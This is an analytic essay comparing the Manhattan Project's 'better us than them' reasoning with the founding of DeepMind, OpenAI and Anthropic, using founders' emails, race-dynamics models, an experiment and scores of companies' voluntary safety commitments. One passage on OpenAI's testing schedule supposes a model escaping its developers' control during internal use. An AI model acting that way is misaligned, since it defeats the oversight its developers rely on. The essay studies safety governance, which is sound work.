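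Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had convinced himself of much the same thing. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him recalling that his plan "never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans". His argument differs slightly from the one AI leaders make, because it depended only on Hitler not being the only person with a bomb, and not on the Allies being more careful engineers than the Germans.

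Ord thinks the race was reasonable, and the evidence from before 1942 supports him. Germany had made a political commitment early. It also had the industry, since it later spent more on V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, its physicists ran a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed. Germany's main weakness was that many of its best scientists had fled, and several were working for the Allies.

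But Germany decided against a large bomb program in June 1942. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* argues that the Allies had no rival from then on, and that their scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. The decade is a guess, but Ord's figures show that the United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Nearly all the spending therefore came after Germany's decision, which the Allies did not know about at the time.

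### One scientist leaves

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944. That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat was shocked. He also saw how much money and labor the Americans needed, and he doubted that Germany could match that in the middle of a war. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that fear of the Germans was the only reason he had worked on the bomb (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

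Late in 1944 it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear the Germans would fail.

Rotblat's *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) gives the reasons his colleagues offered for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their predictions were right, and these scientists planned to discuss the bomb's use only after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat considered all these people a conscientious minority. He wrote that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

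This is the recollection, four decades later, of one man who had left the project. Brown's biography, *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), calls his departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's account, "but no less noble". James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, wanted him back in Liverpool, where his experience was valuable, so he probably gave up less by leaving than many others would have. Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his story. Even if parts of his account are wrong, nearly everyone else stayed on the project.

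### Why nearly everyone else stayed

Secrecy made it harder for scientists to leave together. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos ordered Rotblat not to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. At evening meetings in the laboratory, 20 or more scientists debated what to do with Germany after the war, but said little about the bomb. The concealment was deliberate, so it was not structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense. It also cannot explain why people kept working after Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, since everyone knew of the surrender. The first test took place ten weeks later.

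Some scientists objected to the government's plan to use the bomb on Japan without warning. In Chicago, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck wrote *The Franck Report* (1945) after hearing of the plan. They predicted that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years and wanted international control to prevent an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb over an uninhabited area in front of representatives of the future United Nations, according to La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*. The government's advisory committee reaffirmed its decision on 21 June. Even these dissenters did not ask their colleagues to stop, since a demonstration required a working bomb.

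The hope of ending the war is the most respectable reason for staying. In March 1945 a single American air raid on Tokyo killed about 100,000 people with conventional bombs, and nobody knew how long Japan would keep fighting. Scientists could therefore reasonably believe that their work would save lives, though this was not why most of the refugees from Hitler had joined. Japan announced its surrender six days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the Soviet attack on Japanese forces would have made Japan surrender without the atomic bombs.

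Compton once asked Groves whether he put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. According to CERN Courier, Groves answered that mankind came first, but challenged Compton to name any agency that could serve it better than the United States. This is the "better us than them" argument applied to any rival, so Germany's defeat could not have refuted it.

The historian Richard Rhodes offers a more careful defense. In a passage from *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that fiefoe (2021) quotes, he writes that any nation might learn to build the bomb, so the race was "not merely against Germany". The Soviet test of August 1949 is weaker support for this than it seems, because Soviet spies had stolen detailed designs from Los Alamos. The Manhattan Project itself thus helped its next rival catch up. In 1943 the Soviet program had only about 20 scientists. Rhodes is probably right that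 someone would eventually have built a bomb, but this does not show that anyone else would have done so in the 1940s.

Momentum probably connects these reasons for continuing. By 1945, the scientists had spent years on the problem and were close to solving it, and the project's timetable required a bomb before the war ended. Germany's collapse may therefore have made the work feel more urgent. Most of the scientists seem to have continued out of curiosity and the hope of ending the war, while Groves was already looking ahead to the Soviet Union.

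### The test of the vanished rival

We can test the strategic argument by looking at what people do when the rival disappears. Fear of Germany may well explain why most of the scientists joined the Manhattan Project, but it cannot explain why they finished the bomb after the German threat was gone. Rotblat left, as the argument requires, but most of his colleagues found other reasons to continue.

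That scientists stayed after learning Germany had given up on a bomb does not prove they had been insincere about Germany, because they could have had a good new reason to continue. Whether people stop when a rival drops out is the fairest test of their sincerity when they have said in advance which rival worries them and what they would do without it. Ord suggests that some scientists might have stopped if they had learned about Germany in 1942, which is plausible because Los Alamos had not yet opened and they had much less to abandon. By the time they found out, they were months from testing a bomb.

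An AI company has several rivals, so they are unlikely to all vanish together. A more realistic version of the test is whether the company slows down when its main rivals verifiably do.

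## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of the leading AI companies have mostly feared each other, whereas the scientists of the Manhattan Project feared one rival, Nazi Germany, which dropped out of the race. Altman and Musk started OpenAI in 2015 because they did not want Google to build human-level AI first. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left and started Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk started xAI to compete with OpenAI.

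The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all relied on some version of the strategic argument, which has four premises: the technology is coming whatever any one group does, the risk depends on who leads, the new group would be a safer leader than the one it might displace, and its entry would not speed up the race by much.

### How each company answered the one before

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They needed far more money and computing power than a startup could easily raise, and in January 2014 they sold the company to Google. They set two safety conditions but had no lasting power to enforce them: Google would not put their technology to military use, and it would create an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the board's membership. DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years for more legal independence, but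 according to press reports Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. In 2025 Google dropped a company-wide pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

On 25 May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Tech Emails, an archive of court exhibits, reproduces the message. A month later, Altman suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

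They announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit. Musk insisted on publicizing a $1 billion funding commitment, because a smaller sum would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to his recruits, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that the company could share less as it got closer to building AI, and that openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime.

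In April 2018 OpenAI made the strategic argument official in its Charter. It defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

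This promise follows from the strategic argument, since a company that competes only to keep AI out of careless hands has no reason to race a careful rival. Its weakness was that OpenAI would decide which rivals were careful and how close they were to AGI. In 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause as one of the ways its structure kept its incentives sound. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's commitments in April 2026 but left out the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman wrote only that he expected periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems.

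The clause disappeared at about the time it might have started to apply. In 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if current trends held for another year or two. If OpenAI had accepted that forecast and regarded Anthropic as a careful company, the clause would have been close to taking effect.

Anthropic's founders came from the OpenAI team that had trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why they started the company. They thought that researchers could not make the most dangerous systems safe by studying small ones, so someone had to run an organization that could "both work with large models and prioritize safety". They acknowledged that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called this tradeoff "a balancing act".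 They also acknowledged that working on AI might bias their view of how fast it was advancing.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In late March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. About two weeks before the letter appeared, he had incorporated xAI in Nevada. A pause would have held OpenAI back while a newcomer without a model caught up, so the episode fits the self-interest explanation at least as well as the strategic argument. Registering a company was a small commitment, and he could have abandoned it if the others had paused. But he registered it before the letter asked them to pause, so their refusal can't have been his reason.

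### What the lawsuit revealed about motives

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. According to Semafor, he said that Altman "stole a charity" by converting OpenAI to a for-profit business, while OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes" from a man who had missed out on ChatGPT's success. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. He also wanted Altman removed.

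On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, the court never ruled on which man had described the other's motives correctly.

The emails are more informative than the verdict. In them, the founders made the strategic argument to each other in private, which suggests that they believed it. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". Altman's first message is slightly weaker evidence, because he was courting a rich donor known to fear AI.

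The same emails show how much the founders cared about being in charge. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman sent an email to both Musk and Altman. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," they told Musk. "So do we." They said it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed.

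OpenAI later said that Musk had wanted a for-profit company "to be controlled by Musk himself" and had left when he did not get his way (Fortune, 2024). It also said he had tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla. As evidence, it published an email in which he wrote that the project "needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its own defense, but Sutskever and Brockman wrote theirs more than six years before the lawsuit and criticized both Musk and Altman.

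It is hard to tell fear of a rival from a wish for control in these emails, because either would make a founder want to lead the race.

### Testing the four premises

The first premise, that the technology was coming anyway, is very plausible if it means that somebody would eventually have built advanced AI. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on it in 2015, and Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. But the argument also depends on when it would have been built. If the same systems would have arrived five years later without OpenAI, safety researchers would have had five more years to work. In his email, Altman went directly from claiming that humanity could not be stopped to claiming that his group should go first, without considering this delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that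 eleven years later he, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all supported slowing frontier AI development. They would be unlikely to support this if they thought nobody could control the pace.

Whether it matters who leads depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In 2023, Anthropic described three scenarios. If safety is easy, almost any developer will manage it, and Anthropic conceded that its own work would then matter much less. If safety is essentially impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and a careful leader helps only by proving this and persuading everyone to stop. Who leads matters most in the intermediate scenario, where catastrophe is plausible but a lot of skilled work can prevent it. OpenAI's founders also worried that one person or company would control a perfectly obedient AI. Better engineering would not help with that, so the leader's character and the limits on his power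 would matter a great deal.

The founders' behavior is the main evidence against the third premise, that the newcomer is safer. Altman and Musk intended OpenAI to be the responsible alternative to Google. Within six years, some of its senior researchers had decided they needed a different institution. Musk came to regard OpenAI as a betrayal of its purpose. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose name again implies that the newcomer is safer. These people knew OpenAI well, and their departures suggest that it either was never as careful as its founders had hoped or became less careful over time. Anthropic may be more careful than its rivals, but its founders also helped build OpenAI, so their confidence in a new company is by itself weak evidence that it is safer.

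The claim that a new company adds little speed to AI development has held up worst. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried out its own chatbot, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Even earlier, in 2019, some members of the team that became Anthropic worked out "scaling laws", which showed that developers could improve models predictably by training them with more data and computing power. That finding gave every competitor a reason to spend more.

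Anthropic's first years are a partial exception. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Waiting probably lost Anthropic customers, and it is evidence that the founders meant what they said about speed. But OpenAI started the chatbot race anyway, so Anthropic's restraint delayed it very little.

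Each company founded to put AI in safer hands added a competitor but did not replace the company its founders were worried about. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still competing in September 2026, when they signed the same voluntary safety accord at the White House.

### When entry would lower the risk

An extra competitor can still lower the total risk. Let *a* be the risk that a newcomer adds by making the race faster. Here, let *q* be the chance that it displaces a worse leader, and *d* be how much riskier that leader would be than the newcomer. Entry changes the total risk by *a* − *qd*.

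Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of displacing the leader and would be 5 percentage points less likely than the leader to cause a catastrophe. The expected reduction in risk is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points, so entry helps only if the faster race adds less risk than that. If the founders have overestimated their safety advantage by a factor of two, the limit falls to 0.75 points. Most people think they are more careful than their competitors, so the second figure deserves at least as much attention as the first.

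The benefit also tends to shrink with each careful newcomer, because the newcomer may be taking the lead from the previous careful newcomer. If Anthropic takes the lead from OpenAI, *d* is the difference between those two companies, no matter how reckless Google might have been.

The formula leaves out anything a company achieves without leading, such as research its rivals adopt or laws it helps pass. If these reduce the risk by *b* points, entry helps whenever *a* is less than *qd* + *b*. If *b* is 1 point, the company in the example could add up to 2.5 points of risk by speeding up development and still do more good than harm. Most of the serious disagreement about Anthropic is about the sizes of *a* and *b*, which nobody has measured.

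### Why more competitors can mean less safety

Two years before Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI could go wrong. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

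A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins. Since it wins with probability 1/*n*, it loses *ε*/*n*. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing course alone, when the gain equals the loss. This happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if this value is more than 1.

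For example, when *μ* is 2, the most capable team can lead the least capable by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. With maximum enmity, two teams choose full safety, but three choose a safety level of two-thirds, which makes the chance of disaster 33 percent. With five teams, the chance is 60 percent. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won. Halving the enmity among five teams cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent.

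In this example, more information raises the risk. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's face no risk. If each learns its own capability, the risk rises to 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances to compensate. If both capabilities are public, it rises to 42 percent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. But public information can be safer than private when capability matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and it matters a lot, since the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take chances.

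The model is very simple, and no real company chooses its safety level once and for all. Its most useful feature is enmity, because a founder who fears what a rival would do with a working AI has a high value of *e*. Musk's emails about DeepMind are a good example of this fear. If several founders fear each other in this way, the fear that led them to enter the field also gives each a reason to take fewer precautions.

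### Newer models and an experiment

Economists have recently asked how much the number of competitors matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their computing power between research and other uses. Each can win a commercial prize by arriving early, but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The model covers their progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

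| Companies | Duration | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common limit chosen to maximize their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so none of these numbers is an estimate of the real danger. In the model, a third company adds 22 points of risk. If it has a 30 percent chance of displacing a worse leader, it would have to be about 73 points safer than that leader to offset the added risk. A fourth adds 6 points and, with the same chance, would need to be 20 points safer. A fifth adds nothing, because the other four already put as much computing power into research as the model allows. The strategic argument would therefore have been weakest for the early entrants and would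 be stronger for a company joining a race already at full speed. This conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that an extra company adds no danger of its own. When he drops that assumption, total risk keeps rising up to the fifth company.

Companies in such a race may continue even when they expect it to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why a chief executive who warns of disaster keeps building, even if he doesn't believe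 his company is safer than the rest.

But the models differ on whether a careful company can change how the others behave. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to caution, and a cautious public project can sometimes make the race safer. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and when the prize is small enough, a little restraint by one company makes its rivals speed up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds that firms sometimes delay entry to learn from others' mistakes, so competition does not always make firms hurry.

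The two models also give different answers about whether a race is safer when rivals can see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms respond to each other's progress over time, and self-interested firms can sustain a safe pace if the danger is great enough. Hidden progress makes this harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that seeing a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous, because teams in their model choose only once, so a team can exploit what it knows about a rival but cannot reward the rival's restraint. Real companies watch each other continuously, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is probably the better guide.

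*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

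The predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A further analysis found that among 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The experiment is modest evidence, because the players risked only their own winnings and were not running companies. But it suggests that people in a race react more to their rivals than to the size of the danger. If that is true of AI companies, frightening estimates of the risk are less likely to slow the industry down.

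### The best defense and the best objection

The strongest reason for a careful company to be at the frontier is that some safety research may be impossible elsewhere. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some promising methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers according to written principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing proof will require working with them. OpenAI wrote the same year that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

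This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for founding another company to build them. Researchers could in principle study existing companies' models, though those companies would decide what the researchers could see and publish. An independent laboratory avoids that problem, but it has to pay for its computers, usually by selling a competitive product. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the enormous incentives to accelerate that the company's founders, funders and employees would face. The essay also doesn't explain why other laboratories would take notice of the company's safety work.

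A leading company can also influence the law. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois requiring developers to be more open about safety. He now wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Legislators probably listen more to a company whose proposal could lose it money than to an activist. But this is Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence, and the state laws require disclosure without limiting what anyone may build.

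The best objection is that every company can make the same argument for itself. DeepMind's founders could have made it against Google, Altman and Musk did make it against DeepMind, and each later group could make it against OpenAI, but they cannot all be the safest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a group that enters because others are racing helps make its own premise true.

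The objection remains even if all the founders are honest and most people judge their own carefulness well. Suppose another company would make the world more dangerous, and ten groups independently consider starting one. If each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its entry would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Any group that enters will have made this mistake, and will sincerely believe that its entry helps.

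A founder who knows this should want outsiders to be able to check whether the company still behaves as the argument requires. OpenAI promised in its Charter to assist a safer rival, which could have given outsiders such a check if OpenAI had let someone else decide when the promise applied. Anthropic tried a different kind of commitment in September 2023, when it wrote into company policy the conditions under which it would pause.

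## The industry's voluntary safety promises

Anthropic's policy was one of several voluntary safety promises that AI companies made from 2023 on, some of them to governments. The promises carried no penalties. Sociologists have studied for decades why organizations make such formal commitments and how much the commitments change what the organizations do.

### Why organizations adopt policies they do not follow

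In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt rules, departments and job titles because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them. These formal structures earn legitimacy even if they do nothing for the work, and when they would interfere with the work, the organization keeps the two separate. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school. The principal introduces a program to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. The school may also play down any measure of achievement that would show whether the program works.

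Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that policy-practice decoupling, in which a company ignores its own policy, was giving way to means-ends decoupling, in which it follows the policy but the policy does little for its goal. Outsiders now demand more transparency and treat a company that ignores its own policy as dishonest, so following the policy is safer. Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling mainly where results are hard to measure. AI safety is an extreme case, because nobody can measure how much a test has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened.

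xAI provides an example of policy-practice decoupling. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its safety framework to sharing them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that xAI's draft framework had contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

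OpenAI's use of outside experts to test its models is an example of means-ends decoupling. The company told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing on that schedule is compatible with a promise to test models before the public gets them, but it would not prevent a model from doing harm inside the company before the tests are finished, for example by escaping its developers' control. OpenAI was the only company to disclose anything on this point, so its rivals may be no better.

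### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to look for dangers in their own models by attacking them, which is called red teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to guard their model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to check whether they kept them.

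At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed further commitments, and others joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 companies had published one and six had not, among them Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Two years after the summit, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework.

### Scoring the promises

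*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed 76 percent of the time and settled their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

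The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies tended to do well where a promise was easy to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling audio and images, partly because those that produced neither received the points automatically. They averaged 23 percent on protecting model weights, and most scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

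A zero means the researchers found no public proof, so a company may still have kept its promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail. A high score is also hard to interpret, because a company may have been testing its models before it promised to.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what the safety frameworks commit each company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which ones are acceptable, reduces them, and divides responsibility for them. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0 percent for not mentioning it to 100 percent for an exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher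 proposed each score and two others reviewed it.

Anthropic had the highest score, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard for a young field. Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. A framework that combined the best existing treatment of every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. A company can appoint a risk officer or involve an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough. Yet only Anthropic described a position like risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention involving an internal auditor.

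The researchers assumed each company would follow its framework, so a company that broke its promises could outscore a careful one that published little. They also checked whether a framework contained a threshold without judging whether it was set at the right level. A company could do well on that criterion with a threshold too high to stop it from releasing a dangerous model. G42's third-place score also deserves some caution, because the researchers' nonprofit, SaferAI, had helped the Abu Dhabi company write its framework.

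The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes an index that covers the companies' conduct more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

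The table gives the scores of every company that appears in at least two of the studies.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
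| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 |

The other White House signatories scored between 13 and 53 percent. The remaining frameworks, from G42, Magic and Naver, scored 24, 11 and 10 percent respectively. In the index, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three studies, but the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three reward companies for publishing, and the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organized against building superintelligence. It acknowledges that it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were true.

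Published text is good evidence of how a promise has changed. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make their precautions depend on what competitors do. The strategic argument and self-interest explain these changes equally well. Pure decoupling explains them less easily, because a company that never expected a pledge to affect its releases would have had little reason to attract criticism by weakening it.

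None of the three studies systematically measured whether a safety policy had ever delayed a release or redirected spending. Numerical promises, such as the share of computing power that OpenAI offered its safety researchers in 2023, are the easiest to check. A safety policy may have delayed at least one release. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and released a successor to the public only after adding safeguards. The restriction probably cost it sales. But a company might hold back a powerful hacking tool simply because it feared lawsuits, so the case is evidence for Anthropic's safety framework only if the framework affected the decision.

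### How policy meets daily work

Researchers have also interviewed the people who are supposed to put such policies into practice. Almost all of these studies concern ordinary harms, such as bias, loss of privacy and offensive content. No study has covered the staff who test frontier models for catastrophic dangers. These staff may have more influence than ethics staff elsewhere, because some work for companies founded with safety as their stated purpose. They may also face more pressure, because a delay could let a competitor get ahead.

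Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The companies had at least about 6,000 employees, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic at the time but may include larger companies with their own frontier laboratories. The ethics staff said their colleagues were usually friendly and agreed with them in principle. But the ethics staff seldom had the authority to change a product, and teams often consulted them only when a launch was close. One woman said the typical answer was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Companies also judged product teams by metrics such as revenue and monthly users, and few ethics staff could prove with numbers that they had prevented a harm. Frequent reorganizations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff depended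 on.

Meyer and Rowan described these conditions, which do not require bad faith. Everyone can sincerely support the policy while the company promotes people for launching products.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers, the group that ethics staff had described as the real decision-makers. The researchers interviewed 25 managers and surveyed 303 people who worked in product management. Most participants used generative AI or built it into other products, so the results provide little direct evidence about frontier developers. The managers did not think the decisions were theirs. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." In the survey, 77 percent said that they or their teams did not clearly know what responsible use meant, and only 14 percent had tried attacking a system to find its faults.

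Smith and colleagues also found evidence that policies matter. Respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done this kind of testing. That is less than 14 times as common. If 5 percent of respondents without a policy did the testing, for example, about 42 percent of those with one would have done it. The survey also cannot show that the policies caused the testing, since a company that cares about safety is likely to have both. Even so, such a strong association is hard to reconcile with the view that policies are usually for show.

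In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work, several of them at universities. The researchers selected people who worked on harms to users, and they named no frontier company. At a large social media platform, four people checked AI-written comments against lists of keywords and discussed nothing outside those lists, so they could do the job perfectly and still miss any harm that nobody had listed. A contractor at another firm recalled that the leadership became furious and ordered his team to halt its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders.

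### When promises become law

A promise made for show can still become hard to break. Employees can quote it to their managers, journalists can compare it with what the company does, and legislators can make it compulsory. On this view, the gap between promises and practice in the first few years is temporary.

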